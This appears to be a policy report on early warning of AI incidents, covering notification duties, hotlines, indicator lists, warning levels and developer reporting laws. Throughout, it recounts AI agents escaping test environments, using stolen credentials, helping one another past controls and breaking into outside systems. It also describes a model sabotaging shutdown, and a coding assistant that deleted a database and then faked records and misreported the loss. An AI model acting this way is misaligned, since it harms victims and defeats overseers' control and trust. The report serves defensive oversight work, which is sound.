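| Kind of incident | Slow build-up | Known place and parties | Past cases | Public signs | State to address |
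|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent leaves its test environment and breaks into outside systems | Rarely | No | Very few | No | The developer's home state |
| Criminals use AI to attack essential services | No | No | Ordinary cyberattacks | Few | Often none |
| A state uses AI to attack another state's services | Political tension, yes | Often | Some | Some | Yes |
| Fabricated evidence sets off unrest | Tension yes, trigger no | Often | Riots after false rumours | Yes | Sometimes |
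| A frontier model gains a dangerous capability | Months | The developer | Few | After release | The developer's home state |

The assumption about time fails most badly. George and Holl were concerned with incipient or slowly developing crises, and the EU's four-year horizon suits the tools it has, such as education and job programmes. The Medicare break-in took an agent about an hour. The ability of OpenAI's models to do this did build up slowly beforehand, but inside a company in California rather than in Australian society.

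A country's political risk is a poor guide to where an AI incident will occur. That agent attacked an Australian server only because the data were there, and no index of political risk, however much improved, would have ranked Australia near the top. The EU's system also covers only countries outside the EU, whereas an AI warning system has to monitor the government's own networks first.

Diplomats cannot begin to calm a dispute when the attacker is unknown. In late November 2026, an attack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said it was "enabled using AI tools", but the authorities had not determined who was behind it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If operators lose control of an AI system, there may be no hostile party at all, only a system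 doing something they did not want.

AI early warning has far fewer past cases to draw on than conflict early warning. The EU index uses data from 175 countries over about 30 years, more than 5,000 country-years, while Gomez and colleagues had only ten incidents for their test of escalation rules. More AI cases will accumulate, but that will not fully solve the problem because old cases go out of date. A poor country with a recent civil war is at risk today for much the same reasons as in 1995, whereas an incident from early 2026 involved models that attackers have since replaced with stronger ones. Deaths are also the wrong measure for AI incidents. A model that counts 25 deaths as the start of a conflict would record nothing if an AI agent disabled a country's tax system, which it could do without killing anyone.

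Conflict analysts can read speeches, count protests and look at satellite pictures of troops. But the early signs of the Hugging Face attack were messages between agents on an internal OpenAI service, which no embassy or newspaper could have seen. Outsiders also tend to learn of a capability only when the developer publishes test results or releases the model. Fabricated evidence is the exception, because a fake video has to reach the public, where analysts can see it too, before it can start a riot.

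The last assumption still holds in part. When a conflict looms, the EU can offer a government mediation, aid or observers. No government ordered the agent into the Medicare portal, so Australia dealt with OpenAI. But a developer has offices, staff and computers somewhere, and the state where they are can compel it to answer questions, so that state is worth talking to even when it did nothing wrong. Such talks help less against a criminal group that runs a freely downloadable model on rented machines in several countries.

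### Incidents that grow out of old quarrels

A defender of conflict early warning could object that this test unfairly singles out break-ins. Some AI incidents do harm only because people were already angry. A faked recording of a police officer insulting a minority will cause little trouble in a town where the two groups get on, but could cause deaths where they were fighting a year ago. Although the recording may take only minutes to make, the anger that makes it dangerous builds over years, and existing systems roughly measure that anger.

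This objection is correct for fabricated evidence, and partly correct for attacks by states, which tend to follow political disputes that embassies already report on. In such cases an official should use the conflict index and the delegations' reports to judge where a fake would be dangerous, and monitoring of online platforms to detect whether one is spreading. The list of dangerous places changes slowly enough for a yearly update. For each place on it, a government can work out in advance who will check a recording, which local leaders will be believed if they deny it, and how to reach them at night.

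The EU could do some of this with its existing procedures. Its departments may add a country to the yearly list when a risky election approaches, and the Commission allows an analysis to focus on one danger, such as elections or "hybrid risks" (which include disinformation and sabotage). A few questions about fabricated evidence would fit into the same workshop. The shorter-range scanning also helps. Bressan cites the violence that broke out in Sudan in April 2023 as the kind of situation it can detect about six months ahead.

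But the method is weak in peaceful countries, because the forecasts it relies on are weak there. On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in northern England. False claims about the attacker's identity spread online, and a riot broke out in the town the next day, followed by others across England. The claims spread without the need for AI, though AI would have made them easier to illustrate. England had no recent armed conflict for a model to learn from, and the riots did not count as a conflict under the EU index's definition because they killed nobody. British officials had about a day between the killings and the first riot. They would have needed local knowledge of the tension and a way to see the rumour spreading, which a ranking of countries would not have provided.

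### Duties to notify

States that cannot predict an accident abroad can at least oblige one another to report it. They did this for nuclear power after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not announce it until the evening of 28 April, after detectors at a Swedish power station had picked up the radioactivity. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which covers accidents whose radioactive release may cross a border and matter to another country's safety. The state concerned must notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of what happened, when and where. It must do so "forthwith", though the convention sets no deadline in hours.

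Its record is hard to judge because serious accidents are rare, but a case from 2017 is discouraging. Monitoring stations across Europe measured radioactive ruthenium in the air that autumn, and calculations of the wind's path pointed to the southern Urals in Russia. The Russian authorities denied that an accident had happened there, and no state reported one. The amounts were harmless in Europe, so it is arguable whether the duty to report applied, though neighbouring countries would still have wanted to know.

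The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, are more exact. A state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event, and then 24 hours to notify the WHO if the event may be a health emergency of international concern. The WHO may also use unofficial reports and ask the state to verify them, and the state must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. The regulations include a short list of diseases that states must always report. Gomez and colleagues use this list as a model for AI triggers that apply before any harm has occurred.

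WHO staff learned of the COVID-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission, not from an official notification. They asked China for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, after the deadline for a reply. WHO's power to act on unofficial reports proved more useful than the duty of states to notify. Two years later, on 24 November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant, as the regulations intend. Within days Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted flights from southern Africa, and other governments could see that prompt reporting might bring them similar restrictions.

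A similar duty for AI would have some uses. If OpenAI had told the US government when its security team documented the Medicare breach on 12 August, and a treaty had required Washington to pass that on within 24 hours, Australia would have known about four weeks sooner. But this depends on OpenAI telling the government. A state's deadline normally starts when the state knows, and governments learn of an accident at a licensed nuclear plant far more reliably than of a strange event in a company's training run. A notification treaty between states therefore depends on each state's reporting rules for its own developers.

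Nuclear accidents also leave physical evidence that other countries can detect. Radioactivity reached Sweden regardless of whether Moscow disclosed the accident, and the mixture of isotopes showed that it came from a reactor. Hugging Face had no comparable evidence of its intruders' origin. Without such evidence, a state is more likely to succeed in concealing an AI incident, which is a reason to reward prompt reports. For example, a treaty could bar the receiving state from publishing a report for a fixed number of days, so that both governments can repair their systems first.

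A treaty would also have to settle which state must report an incident. The developer may be in one country, the computers in a second, the person who gave the instruction in a third and the victim in a fourth. The simplest answer is probably to put the duty on whichever government learns of the incident first, since two reports of the same event would do less harm than none.

### Direct lines between governments

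A direct line lets a government ask another about an incident instead of relying on what the other has decided to admit under a notification duty. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the best-known direct line in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use a similar channel for cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this second channel on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering with the US election. Russia had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails, so the message could at best deter further steps.

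For AI, a hotline between governments may be most valuable for asking whether an intrusion was deliberate. A finance ministry that finds a foreign AI agent in its network will suspect espionage, particularly if relations are bad. If the agent escaped from a test, the developer's government has good reason to say so quickly and help stop it. The person who answers the hotline must be able to reach the developer's security team within the hour. Otherwise they can only promise to look into it, and the caller is likely to act on the suspicion of espionage.

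In May 2024 UN member states opened a civilian version of the contact list, a global directory in which each state can name a diplomatic and a technical contact for cyber incidents. It would take little effort to ask each state to add someone who knows which AI developers operate on its territory and how to reach them out of hours. The directory's technical contacts often already work in the national CERT.

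A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. That was a military channel, but a civilian one could fail in the same way. Governments are most tempted to refuse a call when they are angry or have not yet settled on their own account of events, which is usual on the first day of an incident. Regular test calls help, because an official who has spoken to a counterpart every month is more likely to answer.

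The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting created a way to report an AI incident. According to the Associated Press, winning the AI race against China has become a top priority for US national and economic security under President Trump. That makes a broad agreement harder, but not necessarily a narrow one, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their 1963 hotline while aiming missiles at each other.

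Researchers have kept in contact more than governments have. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, had one leader in Beijing and another at Cambridge. It examined how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI and found that fewer than 30% of them, at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Some of the clearest gaps were in exchanging risk information across borders. A government that contacts another about an incident may therefore find that its counterpart has no information to share.

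### AI institutes, the UN panel and the Manchester Compact

Several governments already have people who could give one another strategic warning. In November 2024, AI safety institutes and similar bodies from nine countries and the EU formed an international network, which has mostly run joint tests and compared methods. China did not join. If the British institute finds that a new model can break into a common type of server, it can tell a colleague in Canberra who understands the result and knows whom to alert, which is quicker than going through two foreign ministries. The network's members have no general duty to share such findings, and companies may show an institute their models on condition that it keeps the details secret.

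The members' budgets are also unequal. The Associated Press puts the budget of the US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham offers the British institute's expertise to other countries. For a small state without a testing laboratory, accepting that offer may be the cheapest way to get early warning.

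The United Nations has chosen a slower approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, and asked it for an annual summary report on non-military AI. Such a report can give governments a common view of the evidence, including governments that distrust American or Chinese companies. It cannot give tactical warning, and its strategic warning will be somewhat out of date when it is published. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks in seven months, which is shorter than the gap between the panel's reports.

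Britain wants to go further during its presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

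Only the second part of the compact concerns warning. As announced, it asks developers to report but sets no deadline, and it doesn't specify whether a government that receives a report must pass it to other countries in danger. Had the compact been in force in August 2026, OpenAI could have reported the Medicare breach only to the US government and arguably met its commitment, even if nobody told Australia. Adding a sentence that requires the receiving government to tell the affected one within a day would fix this.

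There is time to add one. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027, and the British institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards could specify what an incident report contains, and every later agreement would depend on that specification.

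It is unclear whether the G20 will agree. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the group for a global compact on AI in November 2025, with human oversight and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism (The Telegraph India, *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*). A year later Burnham was still asking for one. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A compact without the United States would exclude the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, so it would not have covered either of the summer's break-ins.

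Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Two governments that trust each other could agree within weeks to exchange duty officers' phone numbers and pass on any report that concerns the other's networks. Australia and the United States would be a sensible first pair, since they are allies and both learned from the Medicare breach what such an agreement would have to cover.

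## Choosing what to watch: scenarios, indicators and warning levels

Exchanging contact details helps only if the people contacted know what to look for, and "AI could cause a crisis" is too vague to watch for. Analysts therefore identify specific kinds of incident, work out what has to happen before each one, and list the signs those earlier steps would leave. Officials should then be able to use a scale of warning levels to judge how seriously to take the signs that have appeared.

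### Five families of incident

Most of the destabilising incidents that worry governments fall into one of five categories. The lead times below are rough estimates that assume whoever sees the first sign reports it at once.

| Family | Speed of onset | Who sees the first sign | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous agent acts outside its limits | Minutes to hours, sometimes after weeks of smaller violations | Whoever runs the agent, otherwise the victim | None to several weeks |
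| AI-assisted cyberattack | Hours to days from the first probe | The developer, if the attacker uses its service; otherwise the target | None to a few days |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Weeks or months of preparation, then days until people fall ill | AI developers and suppliers of DNA; after a release, hospitals | Weeks before a release; days to limit the spread after it |
| Fabricated media provoke unrest or a crisis between states | Minutes to hours | Online platforms, local police, journalists | Hours to a day |
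| Disruption of markets or essential services | Seconds to minutes in markets, hours in services | Exchanges, banks, utilities | Almost none in markets, hours in services |

The first four families roughly match the domains in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a blog post that covers loss of control, cyber threats, weapons of mass destruction and large-scale manipulation. Disruption needs its own row because it can happen without an attacker or an AI system acting against its instructions, for instance if thousands of trading agents built on the same model all sell at once.

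Governments rarely see the first sign themselves. Australia's systems missed the agent in the Medicare portal, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why. Hugging Face recognised the July attack before OpenAI did. The company's co-founder, Clement Delangue, said it had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated (Henrys, *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*). Sometimes only a contractor can notice. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test run by an outside firm, Irregular, and Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that AI developers heard about it in late July.

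The lead time also determines which preparations are worthwhile. With weeks of notice before a biological attack, officials can check a report carefully, but markets can crash too quickly for that. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, long before regulators understood why. For events that fast, the only useful measures are automatic ones that officials have agreed on beforehand, such as a halt in trading.

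### Working backwards from the event

Intelligence services call their method for choosing what to watch "indications and warning". An indicator is something that, if observed, would suggest a given kind of incident is coming. An indication is an observation that matches an indicator. For example, troops drawing ammunition near a border is an indicator of invasion, and a report that a particular regiment did so last night is an indication.

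*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) dates the first American indicator lists to about 1948, when analysts began to write down what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. They reasoned that some preparations are unavoidable, since an army must at least supply its troops, move or alert them, and order the attack. Analysts fill in the details from the opponent's doctrine and from what it did in its last real crisis. Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government for three decades, considers the evidence from that crisis worth more than any amount of theory.

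The intelligence scholar Wirtz writes that the method shows when hostile action is becoming more likely, and that it fell out of fashion because policymakers and the public came to expect predictions of who will attack, where and when. The method does not give a date for an attack. American analysts once sorted their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but mostly stopped doing so. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since May, whereas the preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days.

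As a public-order example of the method, suppose an official fears that a crowd will see a fabricated video of staff shredding ballots and storm a vote-counting hall on the night of a close election. The official starts with the break-in and asks what would have to happen before it.

| What has to happen | Sign it would leave | Who could see it | How long before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many voters already distrust the count | Claims of fraud before polling day | Anyone who follows local media | Weeks |
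| Someone makes a convincing video | A request to an AI service for such footage; a stranger photographing the hall | The AI company; hall staff | Days |
| Nobody can refute the video quickly | No live camera in the hall and no spokesperson on duty | The election office | Weeks |
| Thousands of people see the video | Many accounts post the same clip within minutes | The platform | Hours |
| A crowd goes to the right building | Posts that give the hall's address and a time | The platform, the police | An hour or two |

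These signs are not equally useful. Jablonski (2019), in slides for business analysts, ranks indicators by diagnosticity, observability and timeliness. Diagnosticity is how strongly a sign points to this event rather than to something harmless. Suppose claims of fraud come before 90% of such break-ins but also before 45% of quiet election nights. Hearing them only doubles the odds of a break-in. If posts with the hall's address come before 60% of break-ins and 2% of quiet nights, they multiply the odds by 30, but they leave the police only an hour or two to respond. The official needs the early signs to decide where to put extra staff and the late ones to decide when to send them.

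The exercise also shows that the AI step is the hardest to watch. Someone can make the video at home with a freely downloadable model, without any company noticing, and a genuine clip with a false caption might work just as well. The official should therefore concentrate on how the clip spreads and where people are gathering. The election office can simply fix the lack of a camera and a spokesperson.

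Grabo thinks the greatest benefit may come from writing the list, because it forces people with different knowledge to work through the opponent's steps together. In this case, those people would be election staff, police and someone from the platform. Grabo also thinks that ticking off items has never produced a warning by itself. Even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the items on a long list, and observers will detect fewer still, so a mostly empty list does not mean that there is no crisis.

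### The seven indicators and six levels

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the method to loss of control. The paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, draws on four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, follow-up interviews and two crisis exercises. It proposes seven indicators.

| Indicator | Meaning | Sign or example |
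|---|---|---|
| Scheming | The system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply | Gaps in its written reasoning, or invented justifications |
| Manipulation | It exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight, or works with other AI systems to get around controls | In one experiment, models learned to target the 2% of users who were easy to manipulate |
| Deception | It creates false beliefs through misstatement or omission | Answers that differ between tests and real use |
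| Self-preservation | It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It obtains access, permissions, data or human help that nobody authorised | Unusual network connections or requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It competently pursues a wrong goal that looked right in training | A game-playing agent learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been, and ignored coins elsewhere |
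| Model and behaviour drift | Its safe behaviour wears away during use | Unlogged changes to the model |

According to the IST report, all seven have already appeared in experiments or real use. A six-level scale shows how far the danger has progressed. "Production" here means real use, not research and testing.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline (white) | Systems work normally and nobody has observed any indications |
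| 1, low (green) | Indications appear only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium (yellow) | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; and/or sporadic misbehaviour in deployed systems |
| 3, high (orange) | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or once-sporadic behaviour becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
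| 4, severe (red) | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency (black) | Controls have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work and harm occurs at scale; and/or a system has pursued misaligned objectives on its own, with effects that cascade through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

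Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies now. They caution that systems may already be in use at scale by the time Level 4 is reached, and that people may then be too slow to contain them. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* about the framework, Verma says the levels should help policymakers decide when to pause and intervene before the risk grows. The levels can only do this if two officials looking at the same event would assign it roughly the same level.

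### Applying the levels to the summer of 2026

They might not agree about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could argue for Level 1, because the agents were taking part in a controlled evaluation. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the company stressed that the test conditions did not reflect its production environment. But the agents ran code on 41 machines in Hugging Face's production systems, and the definitions leave open whether "production" refers to the AI system or to its victim. A government should count both, because its job is to protect the victims.

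If it does, one break-in is Level 2 and the summer's incidents together look like Level 3. *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* (BOL News) notes that Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins of its own in July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by the time Google disclosed its own in September, it was one of the few AI labs that had not reported such a lapse. Google maintains that Gemini stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company, that no harm followed and that the behaviour was not misalignment. If developers decide what counts as an indication, such an event might never affect the warning level.

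Another condition for Level 3, which doesn't depend on production, is that two indicators appear in the same system. The Hugging Face agents used credentials nobody had given them, which is unauthorised resource acquisition. They also helped one another get past OpenAI's controls, which the IST definitions count as manipulation.

The wording of Level 4 is the least clear. Semicolons separate its first four conditions, so it is unclear whether one is enough or all four must hold. If one is enough, the incident qualifies through measurable harm, since the agents downloaded four private code repositories. If all four must hold, the case is doubtful, because there is little sign of strategic concealment. But the "and/or" allows another way to qualify, which the incident fits well because the agents worked far outside their intended limits and defeated the controls meant to keep them off the internet.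 Level 4 is probably the most defensible answer.

One could even argue for Level 5, since the agents acted on their own and moved through several connected systems, but that depends on whether their objectives were misaligned. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, who denies that the agent went rogue and says it did what it was asked to do, by cheating. On that view, only the agent's methods were unacceptable, not its objective. The attack clearly did not meet the alternative condition for Level 5, because it was over within days.

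The IST report's main example has the same problem. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the loss and falsely told its operator that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2, but they also find three indicators in it, along with concealment and harm, which would place it at Level 4.

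The trouble is that the scale combines two questions, how common the behaviour is and how serious a single case is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, consider only the outcome, which they measure by how much damage an event does and how hard it is to stop. They distinguish three degrees:

- deviation, which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain;
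- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

Both of the summer's break-ins would be deviations. A minister who hears both "Level 4 out of 5" and "the mildest of three degrees" on the same day may well stop listening. Stix and colleagues worry that unclear definitions will lead people to raise false alarms and miss real early signs. A government that adopts the IST scale should rate frequency and seriousness separately, and write "any of these" or "all of these" above each set of conditions.

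### How far to trust the indicators

Most of the evidence for the seven indicators comes from laboratories. Nobody has shown that models which misbehave more in experiments go on to cause more incidents, and RAND found no consensus on which capabilities or warning signs matter most. The events of 2026 give some support to the list, which included unauthorised resource acquisition in February. By May, agents from at least two developers were using other people's credentials. However, self-preservation seems to have played no part, because the Hugging Face agents were looking for test answers. One success is also weak evidence of how often the list is right, and models had deceived people in tests since at least 2023 without causing anything comparable.

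Grabo would revise the list after each real crisis, as American analysts did after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. OpenAI's technical report describes an event that could be used for such a revision. On 13 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it searched Hugging Face's website using someone else's access token, which had been exposed online. "An agent uses a credential that nobody gave it" is a much narrower indicator than "unauthorised resource acquisition", and a monitoring tool can check for it. The 13 May search would have matched this indicator 59 days before the break-in.

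Stix and colleagues recommend watching an AI system's surroundings, because researchers still understand its capabilities and tendencies poorly. These surroundings include where the system works, what it can reach and what its operators allow it to do, all of which an agency can list before anything goes wrong. For example, an agent that can change a hospital's drug records deserves attention even if it behaved well in tests.

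Several indicators also overlap. Scheming includes hiding one's goals, deception includes leaving out important facts, and self-preservation includes concealing errors. The coding assistant matched all three largely by covering up one mistake. Since two indicators are enough for Level 3 and three may be enough for Level 4, an analyst can raise the level just by describing the same act in several ways. Counting separate acts instead of labels would prevent this.

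Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, which found that models took fewer covert actions when they knew they were being evaluated. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence of safety, although a bad one is more informative, as when the Hugging Face agents broke out during an evaluation. The experts IST consulted want monitoring to continue after release. Records of network connections and credential use are especially valuable because they do not depend on what a model writes about itself.

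No list covers what its writers failed to imagine. Grabo's remedy is a chronology of anything odd, ordered by when it happened and not by when somebody reported it, on the principle that "while not all anomalies lead to crises, all crises are made up of anomalies". By the end of June, a chronology at OpenAI could have contained these entries:

- 8 May: an agent attacks an internal service to try to reach the internet;
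- 12 May: an agent leaves a note for other agents;
- 13 May: an agent uses a stranger's access token;
- 26 May: agents reach the internet through the internal service;
- 26 June: agents gain administrator rights over the service;
- 27 June: a monitoring tool flags suspicious activity.

Someone who saw the six entries on one page in June would probably have stopped the evaluation, even without a specific indicator for agents running a message board. A chronology also makes it easier for people to speak up, because adding a line to a log takes less courage than issuing a warning. CIA guidance on anticipating sudden change notes that analysts hold back because they fear raising false alarms, being wrong, upsetting a consensus or annoying their superiors.

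### Hazard analysis of the whole system

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method common in aviation and other dangerous industries, is a more systematic way to find missing indicators. It examines both the system itself and the people, rules and machines that are supposed to keep it safe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI system can create a hazard even when it works exactly as its developers trained it. An indicator list that covers only misbehaving models would miss such cases.

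Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each process, and what information comes back to them.
3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe: if nobody takes it, if someone takes it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or not long enough.
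4. Work out what could cause each of these failures.

The order to stop a test run is one such control action, and it failed in three of these ways in the Hugging Face case. On 27 June nobody gave it. OpenAI then paused its cyber evaluations but resumed them on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Later in July, the order came more than a week after the break-in. Each failure suggests an indicator about people rather than models: serious alerts that staff close without pausing the run, runs that restart before anyone has found the cause, and the hours between an alert and an intervention.

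The method need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, that estimate was made with hindsight, and the pilot concerned service reliability, not AI agents.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and two related methods to a hypothetical AI developer that uses a coding agent internally, which they based on real companies' public documents. Those documents named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could cut it back. The analysis also showed how safeguards can weaken without any single failure, as staff grant one exception after another, reviewers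 face more AI-written code than they can read, and a new model arrives while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the volume of AI-written code per reviewer, and the time from alert to intervention.

These findings are still hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company, so they could not confirm that any of the patterns occurs or say which is most dangerous. They also accept that other analysts might draw the system differently. The method that revealed the gradual weakening assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the safeguards, but a scheming model would be doing so. Hazard analysis also still requires imagination, because someone has to think of the losses at the start.

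A government can apply the same analysis to its own part of the warning chain, for which it already has the data. At Services Australia, one control action was opening incoming security reports. This action is unsafe if it happens too late, as it did with OpenAI's email, so the matching indicator is the age of the oldest unread message.

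## Getting information from AI developers

Most of the signs on such lists appear first in a developer's own records. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts that used its coding tool, Claude Code. After a ten-day investigation, it concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic could see the list of targets and the instructions for attacking them, whereas each target could at best detect an intruder in its own network.

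Developers also test each new model, so they are usually the first to learn what it can do, and they keep the logs of agents that work inside the company. They cannot see what happens when someone runs a freely downloadable model on rented machines.

A government can ask developers to report their models' capabilities before any harm occurs and to report incidents afterwards. Capability reports give strategic warning, but they cover only the abilities that someone thought to test. Incident reports describe what a model actually did, including behaviour that testers did not anticipate. They usually come too late to protect the first victim, but may protect later ones. Reports of near misses can both warn of harm before it happens and show how a model behaved in a real event.

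### The rules in December 2026

The European Union and California are the only jurisdictions where laws written for frontier models currently require developers to report AI incidents. New York's law takes effect in January, the US federal scheme is voluntary, and Australia has not yet introduced its bill.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Models used only inside the company |
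|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Largely outside the Act |
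| EU code of practice: in use, voluntary | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | None of its own | As under the Act |
| California's SB 53: in force since 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | Covered |
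| New York's RAISE Act: takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident", defined much as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Covered |
| US Executive Order 14409: in force, voluntary | A model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies | None | Not covered unless the developer plans a release |
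| Australia's planned law: bill due in 2027 | Probably misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents | Not set | The government, and perhaps the affected parties | Not set; a criminal offence is under consideration | Probably covered |

The EU code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

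The EU also gets some information before any harm occurs. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training, or after the developer learns that it will. Under the code, the developer reports its assessment of the model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. The first notice can come early, but it describes the size of the training run, not what the model can do.

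The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

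Only the last of these can happen before anyone is hurt. According to the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some of the categories to events that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's deadline is shorter than California's, at 72 hours rather than 15 days, and it can start sooner. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could try to postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation formally open, which would be harder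 in New York.

Even the shortest of these deadlines is slow for tactical warning. In the attack on the water company, the developer's monitoring flagged the attackers' account at hour 20. If the developer had used the full 24 hours that both states allow in an emergency, it would have sent its report at hour 44. The report would have reached the deciding official after intake and assessment at hour 60, just as the pumps stopped. A legal deadline can set the latest acceptable time for a report, but stopping an attack in progress still takes a direct call to the duty officer.

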